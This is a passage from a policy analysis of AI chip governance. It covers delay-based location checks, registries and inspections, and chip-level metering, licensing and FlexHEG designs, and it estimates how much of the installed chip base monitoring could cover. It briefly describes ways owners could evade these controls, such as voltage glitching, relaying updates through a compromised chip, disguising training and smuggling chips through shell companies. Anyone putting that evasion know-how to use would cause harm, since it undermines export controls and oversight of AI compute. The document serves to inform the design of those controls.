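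Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. Comparing one new run with the recorded ones identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints remain stable as chips age, travel or change temperature, or that they would stay distinct among millions of chips. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, and if that varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the uncertainty in distance would be about 4,350 km. The fingerprint could still confirm a chip's identity, but the run time would have to be extremely consistent before a landmark could use the same exchange to measure distance.

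### Inspections, cameras and paperwork

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay-based checks with other ways of confirming where exported chips are. The ratings below are their own judgements.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive in staff and travel |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Needs a registry and staff to receive the chips |
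| Delay-based check | High | Works only once the chip is installed and online |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Easier to stage than a visit |
| Live video tour | Medium | Easier to stage than a visit |
| Export documents | Low | Owners can forge them or move chips later |

An on-site inspection provides the most detail, but inspectors have to guard against staging. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that included showing inspectors non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result with attestation from a powered-on chip. Together, these checks would give the regulator the chip's identity and its exact building, which a landmark cannot provide.

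Inspecting by video reduces travel. An operator can install fixed cameras that sign and timestamp their footage, with each camera in view of another. Where that is impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor decides which racks to open. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses fixed cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material. Cameras suit a large data centre better than a hundred small offices, because each office would need its own equipment and someone to review the footage.

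Owner declarations cost the least but prove little on their own. BIS already has licence applications and export filings, but these record past shipments and do not show what a site holds today. BIS also required inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from operators approved under its Data Center Validated End-User scheme. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026.

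Well-resourced adversaries could defeat any one of these methods, including delay-based checks, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend using them in layers. Landmarks would check chips continuously, video would follow up anomalies or provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites. This seems sensible, but how well it works depends on how many honest chips the landmarks can clear. Landmark checks are cheap, but if half of the honest chips also needed a video check, the video layer would be very expensive.

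### Chips that do not answer

A landmark can only time a chip that is powered on, connected and allowed through the owner's firewall. While a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, the regulator cannot see it. This gap is serious because smugglers often divert chips in transit. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

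A registry can help a regulator interpret a chip's failure to respond. If the registry lists the chips that a buyer received and sets a date by which they must first answer a landmark, the regulator will notice when 10,000 of them never do. It still won't know where they went, and by then there may be no company left to ask. A few missing chips would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary installation delays.

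Chips also stop responding to location checks when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year, less than a tenth of CNAS's rough estimate of a 5% annual failure rate. In a registry of 10 million chips, even the lower rate implies 45,000 failures a year, several times the 10,000 missing chips that CNAS designed its inspection programme to detect.

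Some working chips don't respond to location checks for legitimate reasons. Operators of sensitive systems may keep their chips on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, so outside landmarks can't reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, a US bill to require location checks, says the bill would allow periodic on-site audits in such cases. That is manageable for a few large facilities, but if many small owners could claim the same exemption, the regulator would again have to send inspectors to each of them.

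### From a country to a building

Delay-based verification is most useful when a regulator only needs to know that a chip is outside a distant restricted country. Identifying which country the chip is in can be much harder. The 900 km circle around Singapore also includes parts of Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is only about 20 km from central Singapore, and light can make the round trip in less than 0.15 ms.

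That distinction now matters for export control. Holland & Knight report that a US rule in effect since November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to any of those four countries, with an exception for certain US-related parties. A 6 ms reply would rule out mainland China but would not show whether a chip licensed for Malaysia had moved to Indonesia. The rule also restricts exports to data centres that supply more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China. A location check cannot enforce that limit because it does not identify the user.

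Detecting dispersed training requires much finer precision. Every millisecond in the round trip adds 150 km to the maximum distance, far more than the width of a city. It takes about 1,100 H100s to reach the EU AI Act's threshold in a year. Whether an owner put them in one building in Kuala Lumpur or spread them over a hundred offices there, a landmark in Singapore would receive much the same replies. Even with an error of 10 km, the best figure Brass and Aarne cite, a chip could be anywhere in an area of over 300 square kilometres. They acknowledge that detecting large clusters would be impractical unless the system could locate chips to within several kilometres.

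More landmarks would help in places with many data centres. Brass and Aarne suggest that a dense network might even confirm which data centre a chip is in. A regulator could place several landmarks around a known campus and check that the chips registered there were still nearby. Placing landmarks around every office with ten chips would be harder to justify, and slower connections to those offices could reduce the benefit.

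Repeated checks can reveal that a chip has moved without showing where it was or where it went. If a chip normally answers in 4 ms and starts answering in 9 ms, its owner may have moved it. A change of internet provider could have the same effect, so the slower reply would justify asking the owner about it and perhaps requesting a video check. If the reply times of a thousand registered chips all changed in different ways, that would usefully warn a regulator that a cluster may be breaking up.

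Machines could also time messages to one another. The light-speed limit is precise at this scale, since a round trip of 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) means two machines are at most 1.5 km apart. Signing a message may take longer than that, so the machines would probably have to exchange the timed messages first and sign a record afterwards. None of the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald review works this way, and the approach would need testing. It could show whether a registered cluster was still together or its owner had split it up. But chips that had always been in separate offices would have no shared starting point to check, and low-communication training could still let them work on one model while too far apart to pass the test.

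## Could a chip report or limit what it computes?

To tell whether many small owners are training one model together, a regulator needs evidence of what their chips are computing, not just who holds them and where they are. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware (the low-level code that runs it) that reports or limits the chip's location or use for a policy purpose. Designers have proposed meters that count a chip's operations, licences that a chip needs to keep running, limits on which chips can exchange data quickly, and a separate processor that checks a chip's work against agreed rules.

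### Counting operations

Current chips already count much of what they do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic over its network links. Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware, so a regulator could not be sure that an owner hadn't altered the readings.

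*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what a trustworthy meter would need. The chip would take its readings inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the owner's software cannot enter, and then sign them with its secret key, as it does for attestation.

The designers also have to choose what to count. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a working paper by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, lists arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. Clock cycles are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify, but they give only an upper limit on the amount of computation, because a chip uses cycles even while it waits for data. Counting several quantities would make cheating harder, since the owner would have to falsify all of them consistently.

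Even perfect meters would leave a regulator with a difficult sum. If an H100 sustains 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a fairly generous assumption, its output over a 30-day month is

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, therefore takes roughly 96,000 chip-months. A developer could use 96,000 H100s for a month or 8,000 for a year. A thousand owners with eight chips each could also do it in a year or somewhat longer. After a year, each chip's meter would read about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, the same as if the chip had spent the year answering chatbot queries at the same rate.

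Adding up all the meter readings would give the regulator only the total AI computing in the country. To apply a training threshold, the regulator would have to know which chips contributed to the same model and which operations were training.

### Telling training from other work

A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its computing served customers and 20% went to training, when all of it went to one large training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses this example to show why a regulator cannot rely on declared totals.

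Software can often identify AI training when nobody is trying to fool it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have done so with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data from an MIT computing cluster. The data covered power use, network traffic and how busy each chip's cores and memory were. Researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion, and accuracy falls when a job is spread over several cloud providers. An owner could also disguise training by adding pointless calculations.

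Even a 5% false-positive rate would leave a regulator who screened 100,000 ordinary jobs with 5,000 false alarms to investigate. Some owners would have to reveal confidential work to clear themselves. Petrie and Aarne point out that an evader who could test jobs against the classifier could keep adjusting them until they passed. A regulator might deter this by keeping the classifier secret and rerunning improved versions on old logs, but it could not do so under a treaty that required every party to see how the checks worked.

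The technical difference between training and other work may also shrink. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text and learns from scores given to that text, so much of the training run uses the same operations as serving customers.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing is a scheme in which a chip works fully only while it holds an unexpired, digitally signed licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that measures use instead of time:

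1. The issuer, which could be a regulator or the chipmaker, writes a short file that identifies one chip, gives the licence a number and sets an allowance of work. It signs the file with its private key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. Any route will do, so the chip does not need an internet connection.
3. The chip checks the signature using the issuer's public key, which it stores where the owner cannot change it. It also checks that the file carries its own identity and a higher number than the last licence. These checks stop the owner from copying a licence to another chip or using it twice.
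4. A secure counter subtracts the chip's work from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

In the RAND version, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance, so a month's work would take more than eight years. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, since it makes customers buy licences to unlock certain chip features.

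Licensing could limit chips that a registry has lost track of. If a shell company imported 10,000 H100s and disappeared, the chips would stop working properly once their licences ran out, even if nobody knew where they were. The length of the licence determines how much they could compute before then. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a three-month licence, three times the EU AI Act's threshold, but about 2.4 × 10²⁴ on a one-week licence, which is below it. However, weekly renewal would be a burden for honest owners, especially those whose chips are offline.

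Issuers could instead make licences expire on a fixed date, but the chip would then need a reliable clock that the owner could not reset. A counter does not need a clock, although an owner could leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later.

Firmware may be the quickest way to introduce licensing. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support a minimal version within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. The H100 already has secret keys fused in at the factory and secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. A licensing system would also need a protected counter and a service to issue millions of licences. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) suggests starting with exports to places where the risk of diversion is high.

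An owner with physical access to the chip can attack these protections directly. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. An unprotected chip can then accept the firmware despite its false signature. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger defence that needs new silicon. Designers would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each would check for a licence and control some essential function. Each block would also generate a random number that its next licence must include, so old licences could not be reused. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*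 describes that transistor budget as tight once designers add protection against glitching and against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use.

O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken licensing less than it weakens workload reports or limits on cluster size, because every chip needs a licence wherever it is. But licences alone would not reveal a joint run. If each licence allowed 10²¹ FLOP, a 10²⁶ run would use up 100,000, and the issuer would see only a thousand small customers renewing their licences about once a month.

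### Limits on fast links

Ordinary training needs a constant exchange of data between chips, so a regulator could let each chip compute freely but limit which other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. Kulp and colleagues propose a "fixed set", a group of chips that the manufacturer authorises to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. One proposal, which began with a BIS request for comment, would keep traffic between the group and anything outside it below 1 gigabyte a second. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may contact. Chips would check one another's identities before exchanging data, and a regulator could change the cap.

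Encryption could enforce either limit. Every chip would encrypt what it sent, and only approved partners would receive the keys. The H100 can already encrypt traffic over PCIe, the connection between the chip and the rest of its server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's much faster connection between chips, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, compared with 0.5% for PCIe, though dedicated circuits could reduce the burden.

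Unfortunately, low-communication training was designed for slow links. One gigabyte a second is 8 gigabits a second, faster than the links in Google's four-region test. A fixed set of eight chips would also have been large enough to take part in Covenant-72B.

A much lower limit would also hurt honest users. At 10 megabytes a second, loading a 72-billion-parameter model in a common 16-bit format would take about four hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of a limit that would stop frontier training without affecting legitimate high-performance computing, and it rates restrictions built into the chip as speculative.

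Owners could also get round a limit by tampering with only a few devices. Sites that train separately need to exchange only their averaged updates, so one compromised chip in each group could relay them for all the others. Repairs are also difficult to handle, because a fixed set of chips must accept replacements for broken ones without accepting extras. Communication limits might still push an evader from an efficient cluster into a less efficient dispersed run, but they seem a poor way to stop dispersed training.

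### A second processor to check the first

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, based on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions passing in both directions. It could issue signed statements about the chip's work or, if configured to enforce rules, block work that broke them. Authorised parties could update the rules, and the processor could stop the chip if its owner missed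 a required update, which might be due every three months, for example.

To check the work, the processor needs a testable description of it. Petrie and Aarne favour having the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending a block to another chip. Declaring everything in advance would not work for mixture-of-experts models, because the parts of the network they use are determined only as they process each piece of text.

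The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of them. If it rechecked a random 1 in 192 operations, a developer who falsified 574 operations would have a 95% chance of being caught. This assumes that the guarantee processor receives the chip's real data, which is harder to ensure when the processor is an add-on that reads memory through other components.

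The enclosure has to protect both processors from their owner. It could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. The device would then wipe its secret keys or burn out tiny fuses that the AI chip needs to run. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken them. But those devices protect cryptographic processors, whereas an enclosure for an AI chip must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat and would make a broken chip hard to repair. Petrie and Aarne also think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

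Trust in the processor also depends on trust in the factory that made it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to check that a factory had not altered a chip and found that none gave enough protection by itself.

### Following a computation between owners

Petrie and Aarne have a proposal for linking the work of many chips, which is what dispersed training requires. A component called an interlock, on the path that data takes in and out of each chip, would attach a running record of FLOP to everything the chip sent:

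1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and starts its count at zero.
2. The interlock counts the operations the chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every chip that could have contributed to that data and the FLOP each had performed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip already appears in both logs, it keeps the higher figure.

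If Lᵢ(s) is the figure that chip i holds for source s, then after receiving data from chip j it becomes

Lᵢ(s) = max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s))

The total computation behind a model is the sum of these figures over all sources. Keeping separate entries prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, the total is 3,000.

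In the example of a thousand owners, every site would receive log entries for all 8,000 chips as it exchanged updates with the others. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log would be about 0.2 megabytes. The total computing recorded would keep rising towards 10²⁶ FLOP no matter who owned the chips. The devices could then certify that a model had used less than a given amount of computing without revealing the exact figure, the code or the training data.

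The scheme has a serious gap where data enters from outside. An owner could train a model on one set of chips, save it, and load it into a new session as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could inspect incoming data, or that the interlock could accept only data that had already existed for some time. They calculate that if every run had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and a saved model could not re-enter for three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

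For separate groups of chips that secretly work in parallel, they suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough. That would do little against low-communication training. Covenant-72B's contributors worked for 20 minutes between exchanges, so an extra five seconds would have slowed them by less than 1%. Roughly halving their speed would require a delay of about 20 minutes, which would make a chip useless for answering customers. A cap on total unexplained data might work better, because updates to a large model are bulky even after compression.

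Chips without an interlock are another gap because their work would appear in the log only as unexplained data. Owners might also choose not to seek a certificate. Petrie and Aarne suggest making new licences depend on evidence of permitted use, so an owner who refused to submit logs would eventually be unable to use the chip.

Other privacy-preserving methods are no closer to working at this scale. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a statement about a training run without revealing anything else, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large runs. He proposed instead that chips log fingerprints of the model at intervals, so that inspectors could later repeat parts of the training on a computer both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. He left designing a provably secure and efficient version to future work. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that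 Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects and attests to work on its chips, could not yet cover a job spread over several servers.

### From designs to working chips

Prototypes cover only small parts of these systems. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. They also mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing signed records of how a model was trained. *WADJET* (2026) presents an architecture and experiments for authorising whole jobs on accelerators built from reprogrammable chips, which are quite different from the GPUs in a large training cluster. None of this work tests linked metering across many owners.

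The time estimates below come from different sources and start from different points. The range for metering is a CNAS estimate for on-chip mechanisms in general, and CNAS estimates that widespread use would take another four years.

| Mechanism | In current chips | Still needed | Estimated time | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Counters for operations and traffic | Protected counters and signed readings | 18 months to 4 years of development | Does not show which chips worked together |
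| Offline licensing | Secure boot and fused keys | Protected allowance counter and licence service | Within a year for a minimal firmware version; years for new circuits | Physical attack or theft of the issuer's key |
| Communication limits | Encryption of PCIe traffic | Identity checks and encrypted fast links | No firm estimate | Low-communication training |
| FlexHEG | Programmable network cards and small control processors | Enclosure, trusted processor and automatic checks | 2 to 4 years if retrofitting is easy; 3.7 to 7.9 years if built in | Physical attack and unexplained outside data |

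The longer FlexHEG range includes the time new chips would take to displace older ones in frontier development. Petrie and Aarne's faster route would replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, and the programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but their own estimate of two to four years from April 2025 puts it between 2027 and 2029.

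How secure the hardware must be depends on who might attack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a commercial evader will mostly look for flaws in firmware, while a state could open a chip and edit its circuits with specialist equipment. Editing thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, so it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that an inspector can find. Dispersed ownership makes physical tampering less likely, because small owners are unlikely to have semiconductor laboratories. But it also makes inspection harder, and if one owner discovered a software flaw, all the others could learn to exploit it.

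### Faults, outages and control of the key

The case for building limits into chips is strongest when the law cannot reach the owner, for example because the owner was a shell company that no longer exists. Reliable limits might also let governments permit sales they would otherwise block. A second CNAS paper (2024) recommends that the US Commerce Department exempt exported hardware from new restrictions if it has an agreed set of security and governance features.

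Every honest owner would depend on the limits working correctly. If ten million chips each renewed a licence once a month and one renewal in 10,000 failed by mistake, a thousand chips would stop working each month. In a tightly connected cluster, one stopped chip could hold up thousands of others.

An outage at the licence issuer would affect far more owners at once. The issuer could reduce this danger by giving out spare licences, but a diverted chip could use them too. Enough spares to cover a three-month outage would also give a smuggler three months of unauthorised computing.

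The signing key would be an obvious target. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if the matching public key were permanently wired into the chips, the issuer could not simply replace the stolen key. The rightful holder could also misuse the key by refusing renewals to a political opponent or a foreign country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this concentration of power the main objection to remote disablement and says better engineering cannot remove it.

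Several parties could share control. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips accept a rule change only if k out of n authorised parties have signed it, and an issuer could apply the same rule to licences. If each licence needed three signatures out of five, three parties would have to collude to issue one improperly, and three would have to refuse to sign to block one. Requiring four signatures would make improper licences harder to issue, but any two parties could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

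Another option is to have the chips report without enforcing any rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power, but a diverted chip would keep running. Petrie and Aarne also consider a guaranteed minimum level of performance that no later update could take away. A minimum set too high would leave enough computing power for the runs that the rules were meant to stop, while one set too low would hardly protect the owner. If researchers later found a security flaw in the guaranteed version, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

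## Which chips would have to be covered, and how long would that take?

Registries, location checks and built-in meters work only on chips brought into the scheme. Few of the AI chips already sold and still working, which analysts call the installed base, have any of these controls.

The world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 is an estimate. Chipmakers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a typical margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). If that growth continued, the stock passed 40 million before the end of 2026, so each group's share of the stock is a better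 guide than its number of chips.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has the most, with about a quarter of all capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that is in chips Google designs itself. A regulator could cover the 71% by dealing with five companies, and registration and location checks should be fairly easy at their large sites. Features that measure usage would be more awkward on Google's own chips, because Google would be designing the features used to supervise it.

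Leading AI developers often rent chips from these companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both own very little of their hardware. An ownership registry would therefore list the companies renting out the chips instead of the developers using them.

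Everyone else holds the other 29%, or roughly 4.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this share, so the sizes of the smaller groups are partly guesswork. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned most of them.

Smaller cloud firms that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, are probably the most important group after the five giants. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips alone, so CoreWeave could run around 600,000 H100s, or have the computing power of more than that if its chips are newer. There are dozens of other neoclouds, but Nvidia supplies most of the hardware in this part of the market, so a registry or firmware feature could start with Nvidia. Some neoclouds belong to "sovereign AI" projects,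 which foreign governments support. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and the governments behind them might want a say in what the chips report and to whom.

Companies, universities and public laboratories with their own servers are harder to count. Together with the official Chinese buyers and every neocloud except CoreWeave, they hold at most a little over 3 million H100-equivalents. Sales records would identify most of them, but Nvidia's own records might not, because the company often sells through server makers and distributors, according to Epoch AI. Whoever sells the finished server would therefore have to register the buyer. Location checks could cover any of these servers that are online, but usage features would arrive only as owners bought new hardware or installed new firmware.

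Second-hand chips are more difficult still. Epoch AI's data cover chipmakers' sales but not resales, so they allow only a rough ceiling on the number of second-hand chips. At 3.3-fold growth a year, hardware more than two years old makes up about 9% of the stock, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its first owners probably still have most of it. The second-hand market could soon be much larger. Chips delivered in 2024 and 2025 have about ten times that capacity, and their owners will start to sell them as better models arrive. By January 2026, the H100 already brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

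Smuggled chips raise the same problem, since the last recorded owner no longer has them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The paper drafts a treaty that would halt work towards AI far more capable than people, and it goes further than most proposals in trying to find chips already sold. The treaty would treat a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Governments could also buy broken chips to stop anyone from repairing them and using them in secret.

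Epoch AI's total counts only dedicated AI accelerators, so it excludes gaming and workstation cards. Neither Epoch AI nor Scher and Thiergart estimate how much AI computing these cards could supply, but it could be a lot. Ten million cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would in theory match a million H100s. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that strangers will pool their hardware for money. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a large attempt to pool gaming cards for training, but they also warn that preventing it could require serious intrusions on privacy. Registering everyone who owns a gaming computer seems impractical and disproportionate.

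The last group buys chips made outside US control, mostly in China. Baptista and Pan give figures from the research firm IDC in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000, and the whole market came to about 2 million. Four other Chinese suppliers (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon) together had 19% of the market.

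These numbers are uncertain. IDC did not specify whether Nvidia's total included smuggled chips, and Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, claims that his company has already overtaken Nvidia in China, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews (*Глава Huawei*). Xu also concedes that Chinese accelerators are less powerful than imported ones, so Huawei's share of computing power is probably smaller than its share of chips. Huawei supplies only a limited number of customers abroad. A US-led scheme could not make Huawei register its chips or build features into them, so covering this group of chips would depend on the Chinese government.

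| Group | Best estimate of size | Registry | Location check | Usage feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest operators | 71% of capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some design their own chips |
| Smaller cloud firms | CoreWeave 600,000 H100-equivalents or more; others uncounted | Yes, from first sale | Yes | By firmware or with new chips |
| Companies, universities and laboratories | Uncounted; part of about 3 million | Mostly, through server sellers | If online | Slowly, with new purchases |
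| Second-hand and smuggled chips | Up to 1.4 million over two years old; 100,000 to 1 million smuggled | Only if someone reports the resale | Only if already built in or installed | Only if already built in or installed |
| Gaming and workstation cards | Uncounted | Not practical | Not practical | Only in future cards |
| Chips made outside US control | Huawei: 572,000 chips in half a year | Needs Chinese cooperation | Needs Chinese cooperation | Needs Chinese cooperation |

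### Where to draw the line

A regulator could define the covered chips by speed, memory or price, or by how many an owner keeps in one place.

US export controls rely mainly on a chip's speed, scored as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,824. A speed limit is easy to apply at the factory, but manufacturers can design around it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 for the Chinese market. It also applies equally to a researcher's only accelerator and to one of 100,000 in a data centre.

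Memory matters for dispersed training because, in the usual method, each site has to hold a copy of the model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s are enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters, slightly larger than Covenant-72B. But a memory limit can also catch fairly weak hardware. Fifty-four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed 1,280 gigabytes, although at a tenth of an H100's speed each, they would together compute no faster than five or six H100s.

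A price limit would be the easiest for sellers and customs officers to understand, but a fixed one would let more computing through every year. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. At that rate, $500,000 would buy the equivalent of about 35 H100s by 2028, and used chips would be even cheaper.

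Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that bases its threshold on the total hardware at one site. It would require monitoring for any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. An owner could keep two servers with eight H100s each without monitoring, but adding a third in the same building would mean all three had to be monitored.

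They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. They also argue that a higher limit would make it easier to train a forbidden model on exempt chips, while a lower one would be harder to enforce. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably quite easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be very difficult to find. They accept that even a limit of 16 would be challenging to enforce and might later have to fall to eight.

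The number also fits the treaty's limits on training, which are much stricter than current law. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. This assumes each chip does more than three times as much work as in the earlier estimate that 1,100 H100s could reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

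A model that would take one exempt site two years to train would take two sites working together one year, plus any time lost by training at a distance. Twenty sites could reach the EU threshold in about the same time. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by treating separate groups of chips as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the groups work on the same job. The speed test would miss low-communication training, which can work over much slower links. The same-job test would cover it, but a regulator would have no obvious way to find out that the groups were sharing a job.

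Setting the limit in H100-equivalents is useful because it permits fewer chips as chips get faster. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the eight B200s that each Covenant-72B contributor needed count as about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the limit.

An invented country with a million H100-equivalents can illustrate the burden of a lower threshold. Five operators have 100,000 each, 20 have 10,000 each, 100 have 1,000 each, and 1,000 have 100 each. Another 2,000 owners have 24 each, 4,000 have a single server with eight, and 20,000 people have just one H100-equivalent each.

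| Owners covered if they hold | Number of owners covered | Capacity covered | H100-equivalents left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 25 | 70% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 125 | 80% | 200,000 |
| 100 or more | 1,125 | 90% | 100,000 |
| More than 16 | 3,125 | 95% | 52,000 |
| 8 or more | 7,125 | 98% | 20,000 |
| Any | 27,125 | 100% | 0 |

Lowering the cutoff from 1,000 to just above 16 would add 15 percentage points of coverage and multiply the number of covered owners by 25. Most of the added owners would be ordinary companies and university departments. If anyone could bring together the 52,000 H100-equivalents still not covered, they would have 47 times what a developer needs to reach the EU threshold in a year.

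The burden on small owners matters as much as the number of them covered. Scher and colleagues propose moving many small clusters into larger, monitored data centres and letting the owners use them remotely. They think this would not be too onerous because cloud customers already work that way. But Epoch AI points out that some companies buy their own chips for control or data privacy. If a hospital bought servers to keep patient records in the building, moving them would defeat their main purpose.

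A single threshold probably can't serve every purpose. Registration at first sale could cover every data-centre chip, including chips sold one at a time, because the seller would do most of the paperwork. Regular reports and location checks could begin at 16 H100-equivalents, with routine inspections only at much larger sites. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few to be unaccounted for once governments have listed all the clusters. That may have been reasonable in 2025, but it will be less reasonable when owners start selling the hardware they bought in 2024 and 2025.

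### What replacement leaves behind

If sales keep growing and every new chip is tracked, the untracked older chips will soon be a small share of the total, so tracking only new chips might seem enough.

Suppose that world capacity doubles every year and that 10% of old chips retire each year. Tracking begins today and covers every new chip but none of the existing ones. After t years, the untracked share of world capacity is

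(0.9 / 2)ᵗ = 0.45ᵗ

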